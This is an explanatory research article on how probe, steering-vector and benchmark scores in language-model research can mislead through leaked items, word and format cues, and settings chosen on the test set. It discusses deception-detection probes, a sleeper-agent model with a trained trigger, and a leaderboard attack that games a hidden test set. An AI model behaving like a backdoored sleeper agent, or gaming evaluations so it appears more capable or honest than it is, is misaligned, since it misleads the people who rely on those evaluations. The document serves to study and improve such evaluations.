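# Validity threats in interpretability and evaluation research: leaked benchmarks, word and format cues, and settings chosen on the test set

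## What probes, steering vectors and benchmarks measure, and four ways a score can mislead

A validity threat is a reason to doubt that a score supports the claim based on it. In research on large language models, many scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Others come from interpretability, which studies what a model has learned by looking inside it. Interpretability researchers fit probes, simple classifiers that read a property (say, whether a statement is true) from a model's internal numbers. They also build steering vectors, directions that they add to those numbers to change what the model writes. Developers and safety teams use all of these to judge whether a model is capable or honest, but a score of 95% can come from leaked test answers or a word that gives the answer away, rather than from the ability being tested.

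### Activations, layers and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, describe this running list as the residual stream, a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, the list h at layer ℓ is

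h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention part mostly carries information from one token to another and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at each token separately. The numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how a probe works. Researchers run labelled texts through a trained model without changing its weights, record the activations at one layer, and train a second, much smaller classifier to predict the labels from those activations. For a yes/no property, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·h + b, and a high result counts as "yes". Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise prediction error on the labelled examples. Many researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible classifier can learn to compute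 the property itself or fit noise, in which case its success is little evidence about the model.

A probe usually does well on the examples used to fit its weights, so researchers divide their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the first, the fitting set. They use the second, the selection set, to choose between versions, such as a probe at layer 12 and one at layer 20. They compute the score they publish on the third, the test set, and that score is sound only if the test set wasn't used for fitting or selection.

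Accuracy and AUROC are both common scores for probes. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no". AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for deception gives two deceptive answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels two of the four answers correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

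A probe's accuracy doesn't mean much by itself. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what that score should be compared with. Comparing it with chance may overstate what the trained model has learned, because researchers who fitted probes to randomised versions of a model found that even those activations contained a good deal of information about the text.

### Steering vectors

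The usual recipe for a steering vector starts from contrastive pairs, two prompts or responses meant to differ only in the property under study. In the version that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives, each pair shares one prompt and has one response that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Researchers record the activations for both at a chosen layer, subtract, and average over all the pairs:

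v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

While the model generates text, researchers then replace h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. They score the vector by comparing how often the behaviour appears with and without the addition.

According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one early steering method computes a vector from a single pair and adds it at a single token, while its successor averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token of the generated text. A third method works on individual attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part of a layer) and keeps only the heads whose probes predict best. A steering experiment therefore leaves researchers to choose the layer, the strength, the token at which to read the activations and the tokens at which to add the vector, which they normally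 do by trying many combinations.

A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that property. If adding a direction to the activations reliably changes the model's behaviour, the direction has some causal influence, which a probe alone cannot show. Barez and colleagues caution that steering may disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

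### Benchmarks and what makes a score valid

A benchmark score also rests on a chain of steps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim the designers make from the result. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it matches the stored one. About 81% of the reviewed benchmarks used exact match at least in part. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

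A score is valid when it supports the claim that people make from it. A reproducible score can still be invalid. If the answers to an exam leak, every examiner who re-marks the scripts will arrive at the same grades, but those grades will be weak evidence of who understood the subject. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that public benchmarks let anyone check a result, but that researchers mostly report the result as if it were the capability. Bean and colleagues found that just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

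This way of thinking comes from educational and psychological testing. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) recounts how the test theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane tied validity to the interpretation and use of a score, with Kane treating the interpretation as an argument to be checked link by link. The same score can therefore be valid for a modest claim and invalid for a more ambitious one. For example, a probe's test AUROC of 0.95 may be excellent evidence that activations at layer 20 predict the labels in this dataset. The claim that the model represents deception at layer 20 needs further support, because the labels may also correlate with something else. Showing that the model uses this information when it answers requires some kind of intervention.

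### An invented study of deceptive answers

In an invented study that shows where things go wrong, a team writes 400 prompts for a probe that flags deceptive answers. The prompts come from 40 scenario families of 10. A scenario family is a set of examples made from one template, story or source question. One family might be about a car dealer and a faulty gearbox. In each family, five prompts lead the model to deceive and five otherwise similar prompts lead it to answer honestly, so there are 200 of each kind. The files have names like "dec_017" and "hon_017".

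The team shuffles the prompts and puts 240 into the fitting data, 80 into a selection set and 80 into the test data. The model has 32 layers, so there are 32 possible probes. The team also computes a steering vector at each layer to try to make the answers more honest, and tests each vector at seven strengths, for 224 combinations. It then reports that the best probe "detects deception" with an AUROC of 0.95 and that the best steering vector makes the model honest. Four things may have inflated these results: leaked test items, tell-tale words, tell-tale formatting, and settings picked on the test prompts.

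Contamination is the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data or in anything the model can look up during the test. Suppose the team borrowed some of its stories from a public dataset that was already online when the developer collected the training text. The model may then give the honest answer to the gearbox question because it has seen that answer, in which case the count of honest answers overstates how honestly it would behave in a new situation. Contamination can also distort the probe's results, because if most of the borrowed stories are deceptive, any trace of familiarity in the activations will predict the label. About four in ten of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused older material, and they warn that reuse makes the items more likely to be in the training data.

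Word choice can also inflate a probe's score. Prompts about deception tend to contain words like "secretly", "cover up" and "suspicious", and a probe on the activations can pick up those words without detecting lying. The words are then a confound, a feature that varies with the label, so a high score may reflect the feature rather than the property being studied. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and negative sentiment among the cues on which deception probes may misfire. They also note that the developers of one well-known pair of probes concede that the probes can respond to deception as a topic.

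Formatting can also reveal the label. For example, the script that builds the prompts might paste the file name into the text, so that every deceptive example contains the letters "dec". A label-revealing format is any template, identifier, option order, length or field that differs between the classes. Such differences can arise without a bug. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected truthful answers by instructing the model to be a helpful assistant, and false ones by instructing it to play, for example, a flat-earther. They point out that in this first version of the data the instruction alone predicts the label perfectly, and that several earlier lie-detection probes were fitted to data with the same weakness.

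Trying 224 combinations of settings is ordinary practice and does no harm if the team compares them on the selection set. But if the team scores all of them on the 80 test prompts and reports the best, it will favour combinations that did well on those particular prompts by luck. *What Does Activation Steering Control? (2026)* describes a procedure that fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before any test of the answer formats on which it will report. A team can also prevent this problem by sealing a final set that nobody scores until every choice is fixed.

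Contamination can also come from the shuffle, which puts prompts from the same scenario family in both the probe's fitting data and the test set. Each test prompt has nine siblings in its family, and with 240 of the 400 prompts in the fitting data, on average 5.4 of those nine will be there. The probe has in effect already been fitted on the test stories, such as the one about the car dealer and his gearbox. No prompt appears twice, so the team has broken no obvious rule, but the test is much easier than one on unfamiliar stories would be. A grouped split, which keeps all the prompts in a family on the same side, removes this particular advantage.

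### Holding up on new data, and measuring the right thing

The team's score of 0.95 could hold on new data of the same kind without measuring deception. People often confuse the two and assume that a score measures deception because it holds on new data.

Suppose "secretly" or a similar word appears in 90% of the deceptive prompts and 10% of the honest ones, and the probe responds only to these words. Its accuracy will be 90% and its AUROC 0.90. It will also score about 90% on a new random split of the data, or on 400 more prompts from the same writers with the same habits, so by the usual standard it generalises well. But it misclassifies all 40 prompts in which the wording and the label disagree (20 deceptive prompts without the words and 20 honest ones with them).

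*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans (2026)* examines image classifiers trained on data with a planted confound, such as a watermark that correlated with smiling faces. The classifiers had high accuracy on both the training and validation data, but when the researchers grouped unseen images by the combination of label and confound, accuracy in the worst group fell below 10% in several cases.

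von Klinski and colleagues did something similar for lie detection. In one of their tests the model gets a sum, 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and so breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer obeys it. A probe that tracks truth should prefer the correct answer, and a probe that tracks obedience will prefer the wrong one. They ran eight earlier probes through this test and two others built on the same principle, and each of the eight failed at least one. A new linear probe of their own, fitted to different data, passed all three, which suggests that the trouble lay largely in the fitting data and that linear probes as such are not hopeless. Passing three tests rules out three confounds, of course, and there may be others.

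Unlike scores inflated by tell-tale words or formats, scores inflated by contamination or by settings picked on the test prompts should fall on fresh prompts, even if those prompts use "secretly" as often as the old ones. With shared scenario families, the result depends on which families the fresh prompts come from. More prompts about the car dealer will leave the score high, but prompts from 40 new families may lower it. A claim that a score generalises is therefore incomplete without the population of cases it covers.

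That matters especially for deception, which may not be one thing. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so the larger figure is best read as an upper bound, although their experiments on synthetic data suggest it is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance. A probe could therefore measure one type of deception quite accurately and still do badly on a dataset that contains another.

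A dataset's labels can be open to dispute even when no tell-tale words or formats give them away. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that many examples used to test detectors may show something simpler, such as role-play or a trained reflex. One example is a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that a simple linear detector picked out the triggered behaviour in such a model with an AUROC above 0.99. This is a strong result for someone who wants to detect that behaviour in that model. It doesn't show that the detector responds to deception, because the model may be carrying out a conditioned response without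 trying to make anybody believe anything. A larger test set with the same labels would not settle the question.

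## How much a score rises when settings are chosen on the test set: calculation and theory

Researchers usually need an experiment to measure how much leaked answers or tell-tale words have inflated a score. The inflation from choosing settings on the test set is easier to predict because it depends mainly on the number of test items, the number of settings, and how similar the settings are. Before scoring anything, the team in the invented deception study could have estimated how much searching over 32 probes and 224 steering combinations would raise its scores by chance.

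### The best of k settings

Start with a probe that has learned nothing. It labels each test item correctly with probability p = 0.5, so it scores 50% on average, but its score on any particular set of n items varies around 50% with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a probe whose true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score on 200 items is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A single probe of this kind will score between 46.5% and 53.5% about two-thirds of the time.

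Now suppose the team fits k worthless probes, one per layer, and reports the highest score. With 200 items each score is roughly normal, so probe j scores about 0.5 + SE × Zⱼ, where Zⱼ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best probe is the one with the largest draw, so

expected excess ≈ SE × expected maximum of k standard normal draws

The expected maximum has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. It is 2.07 for 32 independent draws and 2.78 for 224, so the best of 32 worthless probes averages about 57%, and the best of 224 worthless combinations averages about 60%.

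A short argument gives an upper bound for any k. Call the maximum M. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tZ₁)] + … + E[e^(tZₖ)] = k·e^(t²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of k positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the last uses the known average of e^(tZ) for a standard normal Z. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), which leaves

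E[M] ≤ √(2 ln k)

This is 2.63 for 32 settings and 3.29 for 224, so with 200 items the average excess is at most 9.3 and 11.6 points, respectively. The bound does not require independent draws, so it also covers similar layers.

| Test items | Standard error | Best of 32, true accuracy 50% | Best of 224, true accuracy 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.6 points | 62% | 66% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 57% | 60% |
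| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53% | 54% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of settings, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Trying seven times as many settings on 200 items adds only about 2.5 points. The size of the test set matters more. With the 80 test prompts of the invented study, the excess is more than 50% larger than with 200.

The same calculation works for probes that have learned something. If all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error on 200 items is 2.1 points and the best layer's measured accuracy will average about 94%. For AUROC, only the standard error changes. A worthless probe tested on 100 positive and 100 negative examples has a standard error of about 0.041, so the best of 32 would average about 0.58.

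The calculation assumes that all the settings are equally good and that the test items are independent. If one layer is far better than the others, it will nearly always win, with almost no inflation. Independence is doubtful when the items come in scenario families. If a probe that gets one prompt about the car dealer right tends to get the other nine right too, 200 prompts carry less information than 200 unrelated ones. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 between results within a family, the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the best of 32 worthless probes then averages about 64%.

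A team that fixes its list of settings in advance can correct for how many it tries. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on scoring machine-learning competitions, starts from the standard result that, for k classifiers chosen without looking at a test set of n items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting this bound to 5% for 32 probes and 200 items gives an ε of about 13 points. So if the best probe scores 70%, the team can be fairly confident that it is better than chance, but its true accuracy could be well below 70%.

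A score from the best of many layers can be clearly above chance and still be too high. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports probes for whether a question leaves out information needed to answer it, and takes the best layer from sweeps of up to 49 layers in one part of the study. The weakest of the main results is an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples. This is about 7.2 standard errors above chance and easily passes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of layers, so the sweep can't explain the whole signal. But the standard error is about 0.026, so if the 49 layers were independent and equally good, the reported AUROC would be about 0.06 too high on average. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because neighbouring layers are far from independent.

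### Correlated layers and permutation tests

Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the activations at layers 12 and 13 are mostly the same. Probes on them tend to make the same mistakes, so a test set that happens to be easy for one will also be easy for the other. Reporting the better of the two scores therefore inflates the result much less than if the probes' errors were independent.

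If every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ between their scores, the luck in those scores splits into a part all layers share and a part specific to each layer. Choosing the best layer benefits only from the second part, so the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For probes that do no better than chance on balanced labels, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the share of test items on which two probes give the same answer. Probes that agree on 95% of the items have a correlation of 0.9, which cuts the excess for 32 layers from 7.3 points to about 2.3. This is only a rough guide, because nearby layers in a real model agree more than distant ones.

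Measurements on language models suggest that choosing the layer on the test set often inflates scores only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the peak accuracy over twelve evenly spaced layers with the accuracy when the layer is chosen on other data, and finds average differences between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which studies probes for false statements by a model, reports a difference of at most 0.010 from a similar check.

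The rise in score from choosing settings on the test set isn't always small. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tests models of electrical recordings from the brain. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Part of that drop may come from validation data that led to a poor choice of layer, rather than from luck in the original peak. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a figure of 0.01 from one kind of model and data will hold for another.

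A permutation test measures what the search itself can produce, with no need to guess the correlation between layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a procedure for a scan over 29 layers on pairs of true and false statements. It records the highest held-out AUROC over the layers, then randomly swaps "true" and "false" within each pair, so that the labels become noise while each pair stays together. It repeats the entire pipeline on these labels, including the scan, and again records the highest score. After B such repetitions the p-value is

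p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1)

With 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. The average of the shuffled maxima shows what AUROC this search would produce on meaningless labels. That average will be close to 0.5 if the layers are nearly copies of each other, and higher if they are fairly independent.

A label-shuffling test must repeat the choice of layer in each shuffle. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a Llama model would answer a request or ask for clarification. He used 100 prompts, tested every fourth layer of 80, and shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer separately. This gives a valid p-value for a layer chosen in advance, but doesn't account for picking the best of 20. The result probably holds anyway, because the best of 20 independent worthless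 probes on 100 prompts would average a little under 60%, and the reported peak was 87%. If the peak had been 62%, accounting for the choice of layer could have changed the conclusion.

Even when a permutation test covers the whole search, a low p-value means only that the labels are related to something in the activations. The reported score may still be a few points too high. The test also doesn't rule out confounds, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with words like "secretly" as well as with deception. A probe that detects only those words will therefore pass.

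### When each choice depends on earlier scores

So far we have assumed that the team chooses from a fixed list of settings, but in practice researchers change the list after seeing test scores. They might drop the layers that did badly, combine the ones that did well, then move to a different token because the combination scored poorly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A new probe chosen using earlier test scores depends on the test set, so the usual formulas for the error of its score no longer apply.

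Blum and Hardt show how much this can inflate a score with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker submits random sets of labels, checks their scores, and takes a majority vote of the sets that beat chance. A slightly stronger version also uses the sets that did worse than chance by flipping their labels, which turns 47% correct into 53%.

Suppose the attacker has 100 random classifiers and the test set has 200 items. Before flipping, each scores 50% give or take a standard error of 3.5 points. Flipping turns every deviation into a positive one, and the average size of a standard normal draw, ignoring its sign, is 0.80. The average score after flipping is therefore

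0.5 + 0.035 × 0.80 ≈ 0.528

On each test item, an average of about 52.8 of the 100 classifiers are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The vote is right when more than half of them are. Since 52.8 is 0.56 standard deviations above 50, the normal approximation gives this a probability of about 0.71. The combined classifier therefore scores 71% on the test set, but it scores 50% on new data because all the classifiers in it guess at random. The original version of the attack, which keeps only about 50 of the classifiers, reaches about 65% on the test set.

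Reporting the best of the same 100 classifiers would give about 59%. The gap between voting and picking the best widens with more classifiers. With k classifiers and n test items, the excess from voting grows roughly as √(k/n) while it is small, and the excess from picking the best grows only as √((ln k)/n). With 400 random classifiers, the vote reaches about 87%, while the best single one averages just over 60%. Rounding the published scores is a weak defence, because Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as each published score is within 1/√n of the real one, which is 7 points for 200 items.

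Ordinary research habits can inflate a test score in the same way as submitting coin flips. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 fitting examples, 10,000 held-out examples, and 10,000 features unrelated to the label. The analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote among the 500 kept features with the strongest correlations on the fitting data. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it checked hundreds of attention heads on the test prompts, combined the heads that performed well, and tested the combination on the same prompts.

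Blum and Hardt found little sign of accidental overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real competition hosted by the company Kaggle. The differences between public scores and scores on separate data were generally no larger than chance would produce. Researchers who later collected a new test set for ImageNet, a heavily reused image benchmark, also found little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people learn very little about individual test items when they use the test set only to check whether a new classifier clearly beats their previous best.

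### Nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy for a fixed search is a separate selection set, or a search confined to the fitting data, as in the 32-layer sweep that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. But small studies may not have enough examples to set some aside for each purpose. With cross-validation, researchers divide the data into equal parts called folds, fit on all but one, score on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has had its turn. If they do this for every layer and report the best average, they have picked the best of k again. Nested cross-validation puts the choice of layer inside the loop. For the invented study's 400 prompts in 40 scenario families, it could go like this:

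1. Divide the families into five outer folds, each with 8 families (80 prompts), and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 32 families into four inner folds. At each of the 32 layers, fit a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth, rotating until all four have had a turn.
3. Choose the layer with the best average inner score, and refit the probe at that layer on all 320 prompts.
4. Score this one probe on the 80 prompts set aside in step 1.
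5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with each of the other outer folds set aside, then average the five outer scores.

No prompt contributes to the choice of the probe that is tested on it, and all 400 prompts end up in the final estimate.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested the idea on simulated genetic data. They created at least a thousand datasets of 40 samples, each sample with 6,000 random features, so that the true error of any classifier was 50%. When they tuned a classifier by ordinary cross-validation, the lowest error averaged 37.8% for one method and 41.7% for another. For both methods, the estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave 54.2% for the first method. Leaving out one sample puts its class in the minority, 19 against 20, which biases the classifier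 against that class. This is a likelier cause of the slight overestimate than the one Varma and Simon give, fitting on 39 samples instead of 40, because there is nothing to learn from random features at either size.

Forty samples with 6,000 features is an extreme case, though a probe with thousands of inputs and 100 examples isn't far from it. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested a classifier with only two settings on 13 standard datasets. On every dataset, tuning the settings once on all the data before cross-validation gave a lower error than tuning them inside each fold, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. These differences were often as large as those between competing methods. In a related experiment with another flawed procedure, they found that the bias was larger for some methods than for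 others, so it can change which method appears best. A probe tuned over 32 layers has a similar advantage over a text-only baseline with nothing to tune.

Nested cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of how well the whole procedure, including the search, will do on new data of the same kind. It doesn't estimate how well a particular layer will do, because each of the five outer folds may choose a different one. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* makes this point and also warns against reporting the best of 124 classifier variants. The paper recommends nested cross-validation for tuning one method but expresses more doubt about using it to choose between methods, because the result is hard to interpret and the computation is heavy.

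Comparing nested with ordinary cross-validation measures selection bias only if the ordinary run searches for the best setting. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes this comparison for two models, finds differences of +0.005 and −0.026, and concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. However, its ordinary run used a fixed setting of eight dimensions, so there was no search to inflate the score. The differences suggest that eight was a reasonable choice, but they can't show how much picking the best setting would have raised the score.

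The procedure above takes a modest amount of compute for probes. It needs 645 fits, compared with 160 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation at 32 layers, and the team can reuse the stored activations. Steering takes far more compute because the model must write new answers for every score. Running all 224 combinations through the same loops would require about 358,000 generated answers, compared with about 18,000 for one selection set of 80 prompts.

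Nested cross-validation protects only against bias from choices made inside the loop. If the team sees a disappointing score, then rewrites the prompts or moves to another token and runs the procedure again, it is adaptively reusing the same data.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Other remedies let researchers reuse a test set but limit what each use reveals. They require a person or program to control the researchers' access to the test labels.

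Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards. The organiser compares each new submission's error on the hidden labels with the team's best so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again. Under the majority-vote attack, nearly all the random guesses get the same displayed score, so the attacker can't tell which ones were slightly better than chance.

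The proof counts the different sequences of feedback a team could receive. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the best score can improve at most about 100 times, which limits the number of possible sequences. The bound for fixed classifiers then applies to every classifier that could arise from any of them. With a suitable margin, the error in the team's best score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability, however the team chooses its k submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(ln k/n), the same rate at which the excess from picking the best of k grows.

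The guarantee covers only the best score so far and assumes that the test items are independent draws from one population. It also assumes one account per team, unless the organiser runs the algorithm for each rank on the board. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. With 100 submissions (k) and 200 items (n), the worst-case error term (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) is already 0.37 before any constant, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for small studies.

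The algorithm does better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin from the variation between submissions. On 4,000 hidden labels, it withstood a strengthened form of the attack, with an error no larger than the gain usually expected by chance from picking the best of k scores. On the Kaggle submissions, it produced almost the same ranking as the existing leaderboard.

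The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues answers more general questions, such as the accuracy of any probe the researcher proposes. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the probe's average scores on the fitting data and the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the fitting score, and the researcher learns only that the probe has not overfitted by much. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. It also adds a little noise to the threshold to hide borderline cases.

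The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing any single test item barely changes the probabilities of the possible answers. A researcher therefore can't learn enough about individual items to fit their quirks. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the number of held-out items if only a limited number of the questions involve overfitting. The items must again be independent draws from one population.

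The constants in the proof are so large that, for 100 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires more than five million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say that the parameters in the proof are not meant for direct use. They chose looser ones for their simulation with 10,000 useless features, and the algorithm still reported the accuracy correctly to within its threshold of 4 points. In a second simulation, where 20 features were informative, the algorithm still let the analyst find a good classifier.

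Probes also raise a difficulty, because a probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred examples can fit its own data perfectly. Its fitting score will then be near 100% at every layer, and because the held-out score will be lower, every question will use up some of the budget. The theorem still holds if the researcher replaces the fitting score with any other estimate. A cross-validated score on the fitting data would be a sensible choice and should use up the budget much more slowly. Still, for a study with a few hundred prompts, a sealed final set is simpler and doesn't depend on such large constants.

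### Which layer is best when the curve is nearly flat

These remedies protect the reported score, but the evidence for a claim that a property is "represented at layer 20" can still be weak. Suppose the probes at layers 20 and 24 have true accuracies of 87% and 86%, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items. On 200 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the worse layer will score higher about a third of the time. Picking the better layer 95% of the time would take about 2,700 items.

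Many real curves are this flat or flatter. Jalal-Kamali's probe stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, on only 100 prompts. He took his steering vector from layer 40, on this plateau, and didn't claim that the peak was special. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) finds that the top three layers differ by less than 0.015 on its correlation measure in every model tested, and by less than 0.001 in several. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), AUROC on the easier data is close to 1 at every depth, so the "best" layer there means very little. On harder data AUROC varies more with depth, but the best depth depends on the model and the type of bias, and is often one of the first two layers.

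A flat curve limits the harm to the score but makes any claim about location less reliable. The score suffers less because the chosen layer is hardly worse than the true best, and because chance errors tend to shift the scores of neighbouring layers in the same direction. In 9 of the 36 combinations in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output when the researchers chose it on the test data, but fell behind by more than 0.01 when they chose it on validation data. In one of these, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. To support a claim about location, a team could resample its scenario families many times, repeat the choice of layer each time, and report the range of layers chosen.

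## Baselines that see only part of the input: words, answer options, lengths and identifiers

A team's score can be misleading even if the team chooses its layers on separate data and keeps its test set from leaking, because the wording of the items can predict their labels. A partial-input baseline can detect this. The researcher removes something the task should require, such as the question in a multiple-choice test, and trains a classifier to predict the label from what remains. If the task does require the missing part, the classifier should do no better than the majority-class baseline, which gives every item the most common label.

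In the invented study of deceptive answers, the team could fit one classifier to the counts of each word in the prompt, another to the prompt's length and a third to its file name. The file-name classifier would be right every time, because the names begin with "dec" or "hon". Each baseline should use the same fitting, selection and test data as the probe. Otherwise the team could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the inputs or from an easier test.

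### Classifying a hypothesis without its premise

The test became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or might or might not be true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. The label should therefore depend on how the two sentences relate.

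Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

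The classifier did well because crowd workers tended to word each type of hypothesis differently. They often contradicted a caption by using a word like "nobody" or "never". For entailed hypotheses, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". They tended to add a reason or purpose to neutral hypotheses, which made the sentences longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. They included a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with an entailed hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors and a neutral one that had puppies running "to catch a stick".

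Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. It beat the majority class on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, well above the best result that anyone had reported (80.6%). On the other four it simply gave every item the majority label. To find give-away words, Poliak and colleagues calculated

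p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

so a word that appears only in contradictions has a value of 1 for that label. They also point out that a hypothesis-only classifier may draw on knowledge of the world. One hypothesis in their data claims that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves, which is implausible whatever the premise says.

Test items written by language models seem to contain similar cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4, but 64% and 72% on SNLI. So a team that uses a model to write its prompts can't assume the wording will be more neutral than crowd workers' wording.

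A hypothesis-only score of 67% doesn't show that a full model gets 67 points of its accuracy from cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models that saw both sentences. The best scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that relied on exactly the same cues as the classifier would have got the hard items wrong, so the best model must have used something else as well, most likely the premise.

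The hard items also contain cues. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two classes, where it still appears. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead of removing them.

### Balancing the cues in a test of argument

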